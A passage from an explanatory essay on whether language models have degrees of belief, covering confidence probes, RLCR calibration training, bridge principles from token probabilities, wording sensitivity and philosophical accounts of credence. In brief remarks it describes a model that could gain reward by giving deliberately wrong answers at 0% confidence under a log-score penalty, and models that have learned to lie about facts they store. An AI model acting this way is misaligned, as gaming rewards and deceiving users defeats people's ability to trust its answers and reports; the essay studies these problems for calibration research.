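Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because two rules can have perpendicular directions and still make identical predictions. This happens if one rule reads only the first number in a vector, the other reads only the second, and the two numbers always rise and fall together. The stronger evidence is that a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy, while a rule fitted to the same model's vectors predicts accuracy well. The size of this gap varies, and Gemma 3 27B's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones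 reasonably well. Kumaran and colleagues had that model rate an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar's confidence prompt asked for a rating with no answer to assess.

Miao and Ungar also calculated the directions more simply, by subtracting the average vector for low confidence from the average for high confidence, and doing the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction for higher stated confidence aligned more with wrong answers than with correct ones. They therefore recommend asking for the confidence in a separate run.

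The confidence direction affects what the model writes. On the same mathematics problems, pushing Mistral-7B's vectors along this direction raised its average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 23%.

*Wired for Overconfidence* identifies parts of a language model's network that raise its stated confidence. The researchers had two 3-billion-parameter models answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. They then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and left the rest of the text unchanged. In some cases the confidence fell sharply, so the model had rated its own mistake above the correct answer. The researchers traced the difference in these cases to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers.

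In Qwen2.5-3B, removing 3,000 of the network's 527,743 connections reduced the preference for high ratings in these cases by about three quarters. Eight of the ten most important components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on two other sets. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports a milder form of the same behaviour. Models that had answered wrongly rated their own answer 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the correct one, although the prompt didn't say whose answer it was.

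Suppressing these components improves calibration. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the output of the top ten with an average lowered ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would score about the same, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. The change may therefore have mostly made the model give low confidence to everything.

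Results from Qwen2.5-3B support the same conclusion. When the researchers pushed the components hardest towards low confidence, ECE and the Brier score both ended at 0.170, as they would for a model that is right 17% of the time and always states 0%. A weaker push gave a Brier score of 0.130. If accuracy was 17% there too, a model that stated the same confidence for every answer could not score below 0.141, so the weaker push would have left the model with a little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

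### Rewarding calibrated reports

Developers can also train a model to state better confidences. A method called RLCR, by Mehul Damani and colleagues, gives each reply a reward for being correct and subtracts a Brier penalty for miscalibration:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

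$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $c = p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true probability, as it would under the Brier score alone. For $p = 0.7$, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40. When the model reports $c = p$, its expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

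The second property depends on the choice of penalty. Suppose the developers subtracted the log score instead. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it gave that answer with 50% confidence. It could get a reward of 0 by naming an obviously wrong director and stating 0%. Training would favour deliberate errors on hard questions. The Brier penalty avoids this because the expected reward, $p^2$, is never negative.

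*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports results for Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained on mathematics. They tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly about general knowledge:

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
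| Reward for correct answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

RLCR more than halved the calibration error on mathematics without reducing accuracy. It helped less on other subjects, where the model was still very overconfident. Rewarding only correct answers made calibration on those subjects worse than before.

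RLCR is limited partly because a model can learn only from the confidences it states. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. The training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If the right confidence is 50%, but the model states 95% in 99 of 100 replies and 50% in the other, the training signal towards 50% is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often.

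After training, the RLCR model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT is a preparatory stage meant to fix this. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question and scored each reply 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. They set each reply's target confidence halfway between its score and the share of replies that were correct. If 60% of the replies to a question are correct, each correct one gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. They then trained the model on equal numbers of replies for each target, so that it would state low confidences often enough to learn from them. The model learned the targets from all these replies but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

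On other subjects, CalibSFT alone lowered ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, with an accuracy of 46.4%, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model was less overconfident in these unfamiliar subjects but worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.713 and lowered ECE to 0.182, with an accuracy of 45.7%. That ECE is still high for anyone who wants to take the stated confidence literally.

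Cacioli reports a clearer failure. He sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B for each training question, counted the correct ones and trained the model to state a matching confidence. His preregistered plan used only questions where the most common answer was right, so almost all the targets were close to 95% and the model had no examples of when to state low confidence. After training, AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

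He then tried again with all the questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model now stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and on 77% of those it gave 95%, so both numbers were too extreme. Accuracy was 49.7%, about the same as in the first attempt. The first training set had no wrong answers, so including them in the second can't be the main reason accuracy fell.

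### When token and stated confidence disagree

If a model gives "Yes" a token confidence of 0.99 but states that it is 70% sure, the two numbers may not conflict. Take the earlier case of many questions that a model can't tell apart, with "Yes" right 70% of the time, and suppose that RLCR has fully trained the model. If it states the best confidence for each answer, it expects a reward of 0.49 for "Yes" and 0.09 for "No", so it does best by answering "Yes" every time and stating 70%. Its token confidence would again approach 1, while the 70% would be its estimate of how often that answer is right.

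Stated confidence is clearly the better candidate for this model's view about Fincher. The case for token confidence is stronger with a pre-trained model, because training on the log score shaped its token probabilities directly, while a "95%" in its text may only imitate what people write after such an answer.

Chen and colleagues argue for token confidence in post-trained models as well. They had GPT-4o predict from overnight news which shares would rise or fall, and simulated trading on the predictions. The Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, rose from 4.24 to 5.15 when they used only predictions with high token confidence, but fell when they used only those with high stated confidence, even though the two signals ranked the predictions fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.74.

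Stated confidence should depend partly on which answer the model draws. If a model assigns an 80% probability to the news being good, it should state 80% confidence after answering "positive" and 20% after answering "negative". Chen and colleagues also object to this dependence. For the same news item, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 0.034 higher on average when it had drawn "positive" than when it had drawn "negative", and they treat this as a bias because the news was the same. Their objection holds only if stated confidence is supposed to measure how uncertain the news is, whichever answer the model gives.

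The main argument for stated confidence is that it concerns whether the answer is right, while token confidence concerns which words come next. Kumaran and colleagues found that the model forms this assessment after answering, partly from information other than the token probabilities. Stated confidence could therefore reflect a mistake the model has already made, which the probabilities that produced the mistake can't do. There is also evidence that stated confidence predicts when a model declines to answer, separately from token confidence.

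Stated confidence often depends only weakly on whether the answer is right. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, models rated a correct answer 0.056 higher on average than a plausible wrong one that another model had given. They gave the two the same rating in 46% of cases and rated the wrong one higher in 22%.

The model's degree of belief might also match neither its stated confidence nor its token probabilities. On the trivia questions where Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, a measure based on its first-token probabilities reached 0.70, and a linear rule applied to its internal vectors reached 0.84. Miao and Ungar would say that the model contains information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. But Cacioli fitted the rule using questions whose answers he knew, so its estimates depend partly on information he supplied.

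Kumaran and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution, because they show that a researcher can extract an accurate confidence from a place the model doesn't use when it rates its answer. Kumaran and colleagues could predict whether an answer was right from vectors at many positions, including some where changing the vector had no effect on the rating. There is better evidence that the vector at the line break is part of the model's own assessment, because changing it changes the confidence the model states.

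## Whether token probabilities can be turned into credences in propositions

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but credences are about propositions. The token "Yes" expresses the proposition that Fincher directed Fight Club only when it answers the right question, and "Sure" or "He did" would express the same proposition. Turning the 0.844 probability of "Yes" into a credence about Fincher therefore requires a bridge principle, a rule for deriving credences in propositions from token probabilities. Keeling and Street consider three such rules and reject them all.

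### Three bridge principles

On the simple principle, the model's credence in a proposition $X$ is the probability of "Yes" after a prompt $s_X$ that asks whether $X$ is true:

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.844 in the running example. But a model can affirm something without using the word "Yes". Suppose another model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.2 and "Absolutely" 0.144. These add up to 0.844, so it is as likely as the first model to affirm that Fincher directed the film, yet the simple principle gives it a credence of only 0.5.

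The additive principle fixes this by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "Yes", a set written here as $C_{\text{Yes}}$:

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

Both models now have a credence of 0.844. A new difficulty arises because some probability always goes to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as Keeling and Street's examples, "triangle" and "Basingstoke". More realistically, a model might assign half its probability to the opening words of a refusal to answer. If the other half divides as in the running example, "Yes" has a probability of 0.422 and "No" has 0.021. The model is still 20 times as likely to affirm as to deny, but a credence of 0.422 would amount to believing that Fincher probably didn't direct the film.

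The normalised principle therefore leaves irrelevant tokens out and divides by what remains:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

This gives 0.844 / (0.844 + 0.042), or 0.953, with or without the refusals. It also corrects for one of the distortions from post-training. In the earlier example, raters who disliked hedging raised the probability of "Yes" from 0.844 to 0.909 by making "Probably" less likely. Under the simple and additive principles, the model's credence would rise. Under the normalised principle, it stays at 0.953 because the ratio of "Yes" to "No" didn't change.

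Keeling and Street object that the normalised principle leaves out hedged answers such as "Probably". The principle includes "Yes" and "No" because they express attitudes that someone could take towards the proposition, and excludes "triangle" because it doesn't. But "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express such attitudes, so there is no good reason to exclude them. If a model gives "Probably" a probability of 0.98, "Yes" 0.019 and "No" 0.001, the principle assigns it a credence of 0.95, almost the same as in the running example, even though the model nearly always hedges.

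Including "Probably" is difficult because the token comes with two numbers, its probability (0.114) and the confidence the word expresses (perhaps 75%). Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine them into a single credence. We could weight each token's probability by the confidence the word expresses. If "Yes" expresses 100% confidence and "No" 0%, the running example gives 0.93. If they express 95% and 5%, it gives 0.89. We can't determine which weights to use from the model's probabilities.

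The choice between these formulas affects measured calibration even where hedging plays no part. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on five sets of questions with five styles of prompt. It calculated ECE twice, once from the raw probability of the answer and once from that probability normalised by the total for all the permitted answers. The two ECEs differed by 0.149 on average, with a median difference of 0.065. At the extreme, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had an ECE of 0.891 by the raw probability and 0.066 by the normalised one. The gap was widest for prompts that led models to put much of their probability on tokens other than the permitted answers, such as the first words of a piece of reasoning.

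### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, a philosophical paper they revised in November 2025, defend nearly the same formula that Keeling and Street reject. Neither paper cites the other. Hofweber and colleagues call their proposal the Minimal Assent Connection. They put the question in a fixed form, "Is it the case that p?", and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent to p, written $as(p)$, and of all those that dissent, written $ds(p)$. The credence is

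$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

The replies can be longer than one token, so "I couldn't agree more" counts as assent. Nobody can list every such reply, but Hofweber and colleagues suggest that using only "Yes" and "No" may be close enough in practice. Researchers would have to measure how close it is for a given model.

Hofweber and colleagues' main reason for the formula is that, other things being equal, a model that is more confident in p should be more likely to answer yes when asked about it. The formula also applies to any proposition and uses only the model's own probabilities. A researcher could avoid the sum by instructing the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", but they prefer not to, because this changes either the model or the text it is responding to.

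Keeling and Street leave out hedged replies on purpose. In their view, a rational speaker says "I am certain" only if her credence is very high, so comparing a model's hedges with its credences is a good test of its rationality. If the hedges helped to determine the credences, the test would partly compare the hedges with themselves. They treat "I am quite sure that p" as two statements, p and a comment on the speaker's state, and count only the first as assent. In practice the two are hard to separate. For example, they list "absolutely" as a synonym of "Yes", but it could equally be a comment on how sure the speaker is.

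Hofweber and colleagues exclude "Probably" because they want to use the hedges in a later test. That reason isn't arbitrary, so it answers part of Keeling and Street's objection, but it doesn't show that the remaining replies are enough to determine the credence. By the Minimal Assent Connection, the model that says "Probably" 98% of the time has a credence of 0.95 and hedges far too much. Someone else could say that it has a credence of about 0.75 and hedges exactly as it should. Deciding between these descriptions takes independent evidence of how sure the model is, which the formula can't supply.

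The papers also want different things from a bridge principle. For Keeling and Street, a principle has to give reliable evidence of an internal state that exists whether or not anyone asks about it. Hofweber and colleagues offer an account of what a credence is for a language model. They say openly that it captures only revealed belief, meaning belief as it shows in answers, and that it fails for models that have learned to lie. A model that stored the fact that Fincher directed the film, but had learned to deny it, would have a credence near 0 by their formula. So would a model that was sincerely mistaken. They doubt that we can make sense of a model's beliefs apart from the text it produces, and without that we can't make sense of lying either. For anyone who wants to know whether to trust a model's answers, though, the difference between the liar and the sincere model is very important.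 (Hofweber and colleagues also think that a model must aim at truth before it has beliefs at all, which is a separate condition from the formula.)

### The same question in other words

Even a formula that handled every possible reply would face a second problem, which is that the probabilities depend on how the question is worded. Keeling and Street compare "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" with "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Suppose that the second wording changes the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1.5:

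| | "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" | "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Probably | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| No | 0.042 | 0.140 |
| Normalised credence | 0.953 | 0.818 |

Both questions are about the same proposition, so a model with one credence in it should not be assigned two numbers. The Minimal Assent Connection gives one number for each sentence because it always uses the same form of question. However, Hofweber and colleagues don't explain why "Is it the case that" is better than "Is it true that". The proposition itself can also be worded in different ways. "Is it the case that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and "Is it the case that the director of Fight Club was Fincher?" both fit the template, and a model could answer them with different probabilities.

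The evidence on how far real models move is mixed. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice options when the same sentence was worded differently. It measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Some pre-trained models stayed below 0.15, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was above 0.5, and some models from the Dolly family were above 1. On a yes-or-no question, a divergence of 1 is roughly a fall in one answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.3. The change in the table above has a divergence of 0.12, so even the stable models could move that much.

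Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured how rewording a question affects sample frequency. They gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model pairs of questions that asked for the same fact in different words, ran each question 16 times at a sampling temperature of 0.5, and grouped the answers by meaning. The resulting confidence differed between the two wordings by 0.163 on average. Much of this could be chance, since two sets of 16 runs would differ by 0.14 on average if an answer's true frequency were 0.5 for both wordings, and by 0.06 if it were 0.95. Matta and colleagues also attribute the difference to drawing separate samples for each wording.

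Their results for nine other models are harder to explain this way. For these models, they report the average spread in confidence across all the wordings of a fact. An appendix gives 214 prompts for 35 facts, or about six wordings each, although the main text gives the number of facts as 1,500. With six wordings and 16 runs each, chance could produce a spread of about 0.3, but six of the nine models had spreads between 0.50 and 0.68. The spread also grew with size among the Llama models, from 0.25 at 1 billion parameters to 0.63 at 70 billion. This may be because a small model that seldom repeats an answer has low confidence whatever the wording.

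A confidence score can also stay the same across wordings because it barely changes from question to question, like that of the forecaster who always said 0.6. In the Qwen model, P(True) and stated confidence changed by only about 0.025 between wordings, but both were close to certainty on almost every question, including many that the model got wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of paraphrasing on individual answers, because an answer that changes from wrong to right cancels one that changes from right to wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 76.3% to 73.7% when the questions were paraphrased, but this small drop doesn't show how many answers changed.

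The most favourable evidence comes from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), which used 24 scenarios in which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. When the evidence was paraphrased without losing information, the estimates stayed within a margin fixed in advance in at least 93.8% of cases. Real changes in the evidence moved the estimates in the right direction. Reordering the same evidence disturbed the estimates more than paraphrasing it did. The estimates had already been calibrated, so they aren't raw token probabilities.

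One reply is that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) makes this point about sentences such as "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box", and concludes that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities. That argument is about the probabilities of the sentences themselves, whereas a bridge principle depends on the probabilities of answers to questions. But a similar reply applies to questions. People often ask "Is it true that...?" about something they doubt, so in real text the answer may be "No" more often. A model that predicts text well should then give "No" a higher probability after this wording. The shift is correct as a prediction of text, but it is also a reason to think that the probability isn't simply a credence about Fincher, because someone who had seen the film's credits wouldn't become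 less sure when the questioner sounded doubtful.

### Averaging over wordings and grouping by meaning

Asking in several ways and averaging the results still leaves somebody to decide which wordings to include and how much weight to give each one. The two normalised credences in the table average 0.886. If a leading question such as "Fincher directed Fight Club, didn't he?" gave 0.98, the average of all three would be 0.917, and a fourth wording would change it again.

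Varying the wording of a prompt works well as an engineering method for improving calibration. *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models* (2024) has GPT-4 rewrite a question in several ways and divides a fixed number of runs among the versions, on the idea that an unsure model will give more varied answers when the wording varies too. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that, in Llama 2 models, spreading the samples over more diverse paraphrases improved the calibration of every uncertainty measure it tested. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that averaging a robot-control model's confidence over rephrased instructions lowered its calibration error, and that using more rephrasings, up to 20, generally helped.

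Better calibration doesn't make the average a credence. Keeling and Street say that something like averaging might deal with the problem of wording, but that it would need its own theoretical justification. Averaging several readings from a thermometer makes sense because there is one temperature and each reading is slightly off. Averaging across wordings makes sense for the same reason if the model has one credence about Fincher and each wording distorts it a little. But if ten people have different credences about who directed a film, the average needn't be the credence of any of them. Better calibration doesn't distinguish these cases, since the average opinion of a group is often more accurate than a typical member's.

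Rewording an answer can greatly change its probability. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) showed that, with an older model, changing "devoted" to "dedicated" in a correct answer raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94. This variation has a different remedy. The paper generated paraphrases of each candidate answer by translating it into another language and back, then added up their probabilities, which applies the additive principle to longer answers.

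Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, builds on the same idea. The researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$. In the earlier example, the model replied "David Fincher" with a probability of 0.4, "Fincher" with 0.3 and "It was Fincher" with 0.1. If the remaining 0.2 goes to "James Cameron", counting each string separately gives an entropy of 1.28, which suggests a lot of uncertainty. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Fincher 0.8 and Cameron 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.50. If every answer named Fincher, the entropy would be 0, however the answers were worded.

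Semantic entropy measures how divided the model's answers are and isn't a credence in any proposition. A model with 0.8 on Cameron and 0.2 on Fincher would have the same entropy, 0.50, as one with 0.8 on Fincher and 0.2 on Cameron. The probability of a single group of answers, here 0.8 for Fincher, could serve as a credence. Using it handles synonyms without anyone having to list them in advance, but the probability can still depend on how the question is worded.

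The grouping also requires a judge outside the model, and Matta and colleagues used another language model. They cite an audit that found about 94% accuracy for this kind of grouping on short factual questions. The measured confidence falls if the judge wrongly separates "David Fincher" from "Fincher", and rises if it merges two different directors.

In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, the entropy of the raw probabilities for a set of candidate words had no correlation with the true uncertainty in the paper's scenarios. After the researchers grouped the words by meaning and calibrated the result, the correlation was 0.74. The model's probabilities clearly contained useful information, but turning them into a measure of uncertainty depended heavily on the researchers' grouping and calibration.

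Matta and colleagues distinguish a model's credence from the distribution of answers it generates, because the answers vary through random sampling, while a fact such as who directed a film isn't random. Even after grouping the answers, researchers can equate this distribution with the model's credence only by assuming that the model generates each answer with a probability equal to its credence that the answer is correct. Matta and colleagues say that most work on sample frequency, including semantic entropy, relies on this assumption without stating it.

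### Text, guesses and events

In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that there is usually no reason to expect this assumption to hold. They distinguish three tasks that a set of probabilities over words could serve: matching how often people write each continuation, producing the response most likely to be right, and estimating how probable an event is. The best probabilities differ from task to task, even for a model with all the relevant information.

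Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone must guess the result of a toss she hasn't seen. She is right 70% of the time if she always guesses heads, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if she guesses heads in 70% of cases and tails in the rest. Training that rewards correct guesses will therefore push a model's probability for "heads" to 1. But if 80% of similar passages in the training text continued with "heads", a pre-trained model would do best by giving "heads" a probability of 0.8.

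| What the probabilities are for | Best probability for "heads" |
|---|---|
| Matching what people write | 0.8 |
| Guessing correctly as often as possible | 1 |
| Estimating how the coin lands | 0.7 |

The frequencies of claims in text match the frequencies of events only under special conditions. If the writers had all seen the coin land and always reported the result, "heads" would follow 70% of the time, and a pre-trained model could learn the true probability from their reports. But real writers leave out the obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Writers can also be wrong. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10% thought the Earth is flat. A model that matched this group would produce that claim in about one conversation in ten, but a model with access to the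 scientific evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a probability of 10%.

The distinction explains some of the sensitivity to wording. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the next word could be "are", "were" or many others, and a pre-trained model should spread its probability across them according to how likely each is. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, and the goal is a correct answer, the model should give the best answer a probability close to 1. Wagner and Abend argue that the two probabilities should differ because the prompts set different tasks, whereas earlier researchers had treated such differences as a flaw in the model.

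They apply the same reasoning to overconfidence. If a post-trained model's task is to give the best answer, its probabilities should exceed its chance of being right, just as the guesser's 100% exceeds 70%. On this view, researchers who call the gap a calibration failure are comparing two quantities that shouldn't be expected to match. This is a strong objection to reading the normalised credence literally in post-trained models. If "Yes" is right on 70% of a set of questions the model can't tell apart, a model that had fully learned to maximize reward would have a normalised credence of 1 in "Yes" on all of them.

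It is less convincing as an argument that token probabilities carry no information about events. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pre-trained models answering factual questions immediately were usually well calibrated, so the text evidently matched the facts closely on those questions. Reward training needn't erase the information either, because a penalty normally keeps the model near its starting point. Suppose the model starts with the correct probabilities for two coins, which land heads 60% and 70% of the time, and training then rewards correct guesses with a penalty weight of 0.1. By the formula given earlier, the probability of "heads" rises to 0.917 for the first coin and 0.992 for the second. Both are far too high, but the model is still more confident about the more biased coin. This fits the earlier results for GPT-4o, whose token probabilities needed heavy correction but still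 helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Spread without doubt

A model's probabilities can be spread over several answers without reflecting uncertainty, most simply when the answers are different wordings of the same claim. A model that divides its probability between "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" isn't unsure how the coin landed. Grouping answers by meaning handles this, but Wagner and Abend point out that there is no good way to group a reply like "probably heads". Keeling and Street have the same difficulty with "Probably".

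Token probabilities also don't express credences when there is no correct answer. If a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10, a good reply distribution gives each number a probability of 0.1. No number is correct, so the 0.1 for "7" isn't a credence of 0.1 in anything. Similarly, a model continuing a story from "The stranger's name was" may spread its probability over hundreds of names, but the stranger never existed, so there is no fact about his name to be uncertain about.

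Token probabilities can reflect a character's beliefs even when the question has a correct answer. Wagner and Abend describe text as the output of an agent whose beliefs and aims the prompt helps to establish, and who may be misinformed or deceptive. If a user asks the model to play a film student who mixes up directors, "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" might get "No" with a probability of 0.9. The normalised credence that he did would be 0.1, which describes the student's belief. This is close to the lying-model case that Hofweber and colleagues set aside, except that here a single line in the prompt is enough to produce it.

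Removing the instruction doesn't fully solve the problem for a pre-trained model, because a bare question could come from an exam, a forum or a novel. Suppose that 90% of the writers who might answer know the film and always say "Yes", while the other 10% are joking and always say "No". The best prediction is then a probability of 0.9 for "Yes". A model could give that probability while representing it as certain that Fincher directed the film, because its only uncertainty would be about who is writing. Another model could give 0.9 because it was unsure whether he directed it. No formula that uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can distinguish these two models.

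### Asking for the probability in words

Wagner and Abend propose that the model state the probability in its text, which they call second-order prediction. For the coin, the right response is then "70%", and training that rewards accuracy favors that response over any other. This removes the conflict between guessing well and reporting the true probability, because the probability is now the correct answer. They allow one alternative, training a separate estimator of probabilities. The abstract in the conference listing, under the title *Position*, contains a stronger claim, that stated probabilities are "the only theoretically sound method".

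Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities current models state are often miscalibrated, and that someone has to check that they sum to 1 across all the possible answers. The method is also clumsy when there are many possible outputs, since a model can't list every story it might write with a probability for each. They regard these as defects of today's models that better training could fix, whereas rewarding correct guesses pushes token probabilities away from event probabilities however good the model becomes. The gains from RLCR, which rewards calibrated reports, support their claim about training. They also suggest that a reasoning model could build an explicit statistical model of a problem and calculate the probability from it.

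The proposal to read credences from a model's stated confidence has gaps. Wagner and Abend show that an agent with a belief about a probability does best to report it. They assume the agent has such a belief, so their argument can't establish that a language model has one. Stated confidence is also sampled text, so it can differ from run to run. It also varies with the wording of the question. In the nine models that Matta and colleagues compared, its spread across wordings of the same fact ranged from 0.12 to 0.64, and in two of the models it was larger than the spread in sample frequency.

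The coin is also an easier case than the film because its bias is a fact about the world. "70%" can be a true statement about a chance, and a model could be certain of it. Who directed Fight Club is not a matter of chance, so if a model states 70% there, the number could express its own uncertainty or estimate how often answers like this one are right.

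## What a number must do to be a degree of belief

Suppose a model says it is 70% sure that Fincher directed Fight Club. Whether the 70% is a degree of belief depends partly on what a degree of belief is. Philosophers have four main accounts, which can give different results for the same model. Suppose another model, asked whether Fincher directed the film, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.844 and states a confidence of 95%. It also agrees to pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he did and nothing otherwise.

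### Bets and choices

The oldest account defines credences by bets. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, traces it to a 1926 essay by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Someone who would pay up to 80 cents for the ticket has a credence of 0.80 that Fincher directed the film, because at that price she expects to break even. On this account the model's credence is also 0.80, and its other two numbers matter only if they help predict how it will bet.

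Williamson doesn't take this definition strictly. A person who refuses to bet for religious reasons may still have credences, including a high credence that people who bet go to hell. But he allows that the bets of fairly rational people who are willing to bet may be at least a moderately good guide to their credences.

The statistician Leonard Savage started from choices in general. Keeling and Street summarize his theorem, which applies to a person whose preferences follow certain rules. For example, if she would prefer a walk to a film whether or not it rains, she must also prefer the walk before she knows the weather. Savage proved that such a person chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, and that only one set of credences fits her choices. Many economists treat credences as just a summary of such choices.

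Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that this works for language models. A researcher can offer a model a bet, or promise to pay it according to its Brier score, but the model can't receive the money and may not care about it. A person's limit of 80 cents indicates how confident she is because she wants the dollar. If the model wants nothing, its answer of 80 cents may be only more text about Fincher, and not a sign of how confident it is.

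### A state that causes behaviour

On the second account, a credence is a real mental state that helps cause what someone says and does. It needn't equal any number that person gives. Someone who is 90% sure might say "certainly" to reassure a friend, and refuse every bet because she dislikes gambling. Similarly, the model's credence could be an internal state that contributes to the 0.844, the 95% and the 80 cents without matching any of them.

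Keeling and Street argue that this is what researchers mean when they attribute credences to models. Researchers cite stated confidence and repeated answers as evidence, but they would cite choices if they meant a summary of choices. They also say that a model's confidence gives insight into how it processes a question, which a summary of its choices couldn't do.

Keeling and Street add that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean the same kind of state that people have. They can be right only if both brains and computers can have that state. The simplest way to allow this is to define a credence by its function and assume that the function is a kind of computation. Someone can accept this account for credences but reject it for conscious experience, and so hold that a model could have credences without feeling anything.

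A credence should respond to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models were accurate and highly confident when they received evidence that fitted the question, but had low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. We would expect the first result from a credence. The second is harder to interpret. Irrelevant evidence should leave a credence unchanged, so we need to know how confident the models were without any evidence.

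Williamson argues that even a credence of 1 isn't the same as outright belief. He imagines Indira, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance of at least one tails is 1, and she bets accordingly, but she avoids forming a belief about whether tails will come up. If the coin lands heads every time, she hasn't been wrong about anything. Williamson thinks that believing something outright involves being disposed to use it as a premise when deciding what to do, and the only premise Indira uses is that the chance of tails is 1. So even if a token confidence near 1 were a credence, it wouldn't show that the model believes outright that Fincher directed the film.

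### The interpretation that fits best

The third account comes from philosophers such as David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him. On this account, a system's beliefs and desires are the ones that make the best overall sense of what it does. The interpreter has to be charitable, which for Lewis includes attributing to the system the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. If a model were trained only on texts that credited Fight Club to James Cameron, a charitable interpreter would say that it believed he directed the film.

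On this account, the credence of the model in the example would be whichever number best explains everything it does, including its answers, its 95% and its 80-cent limit, so no single signal settles it.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether such a number exists. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social-science experiments whose results the models had to predict. They used 16 prompts for each case, asking for a probability in some and asking for a decision or offering a bet in others.

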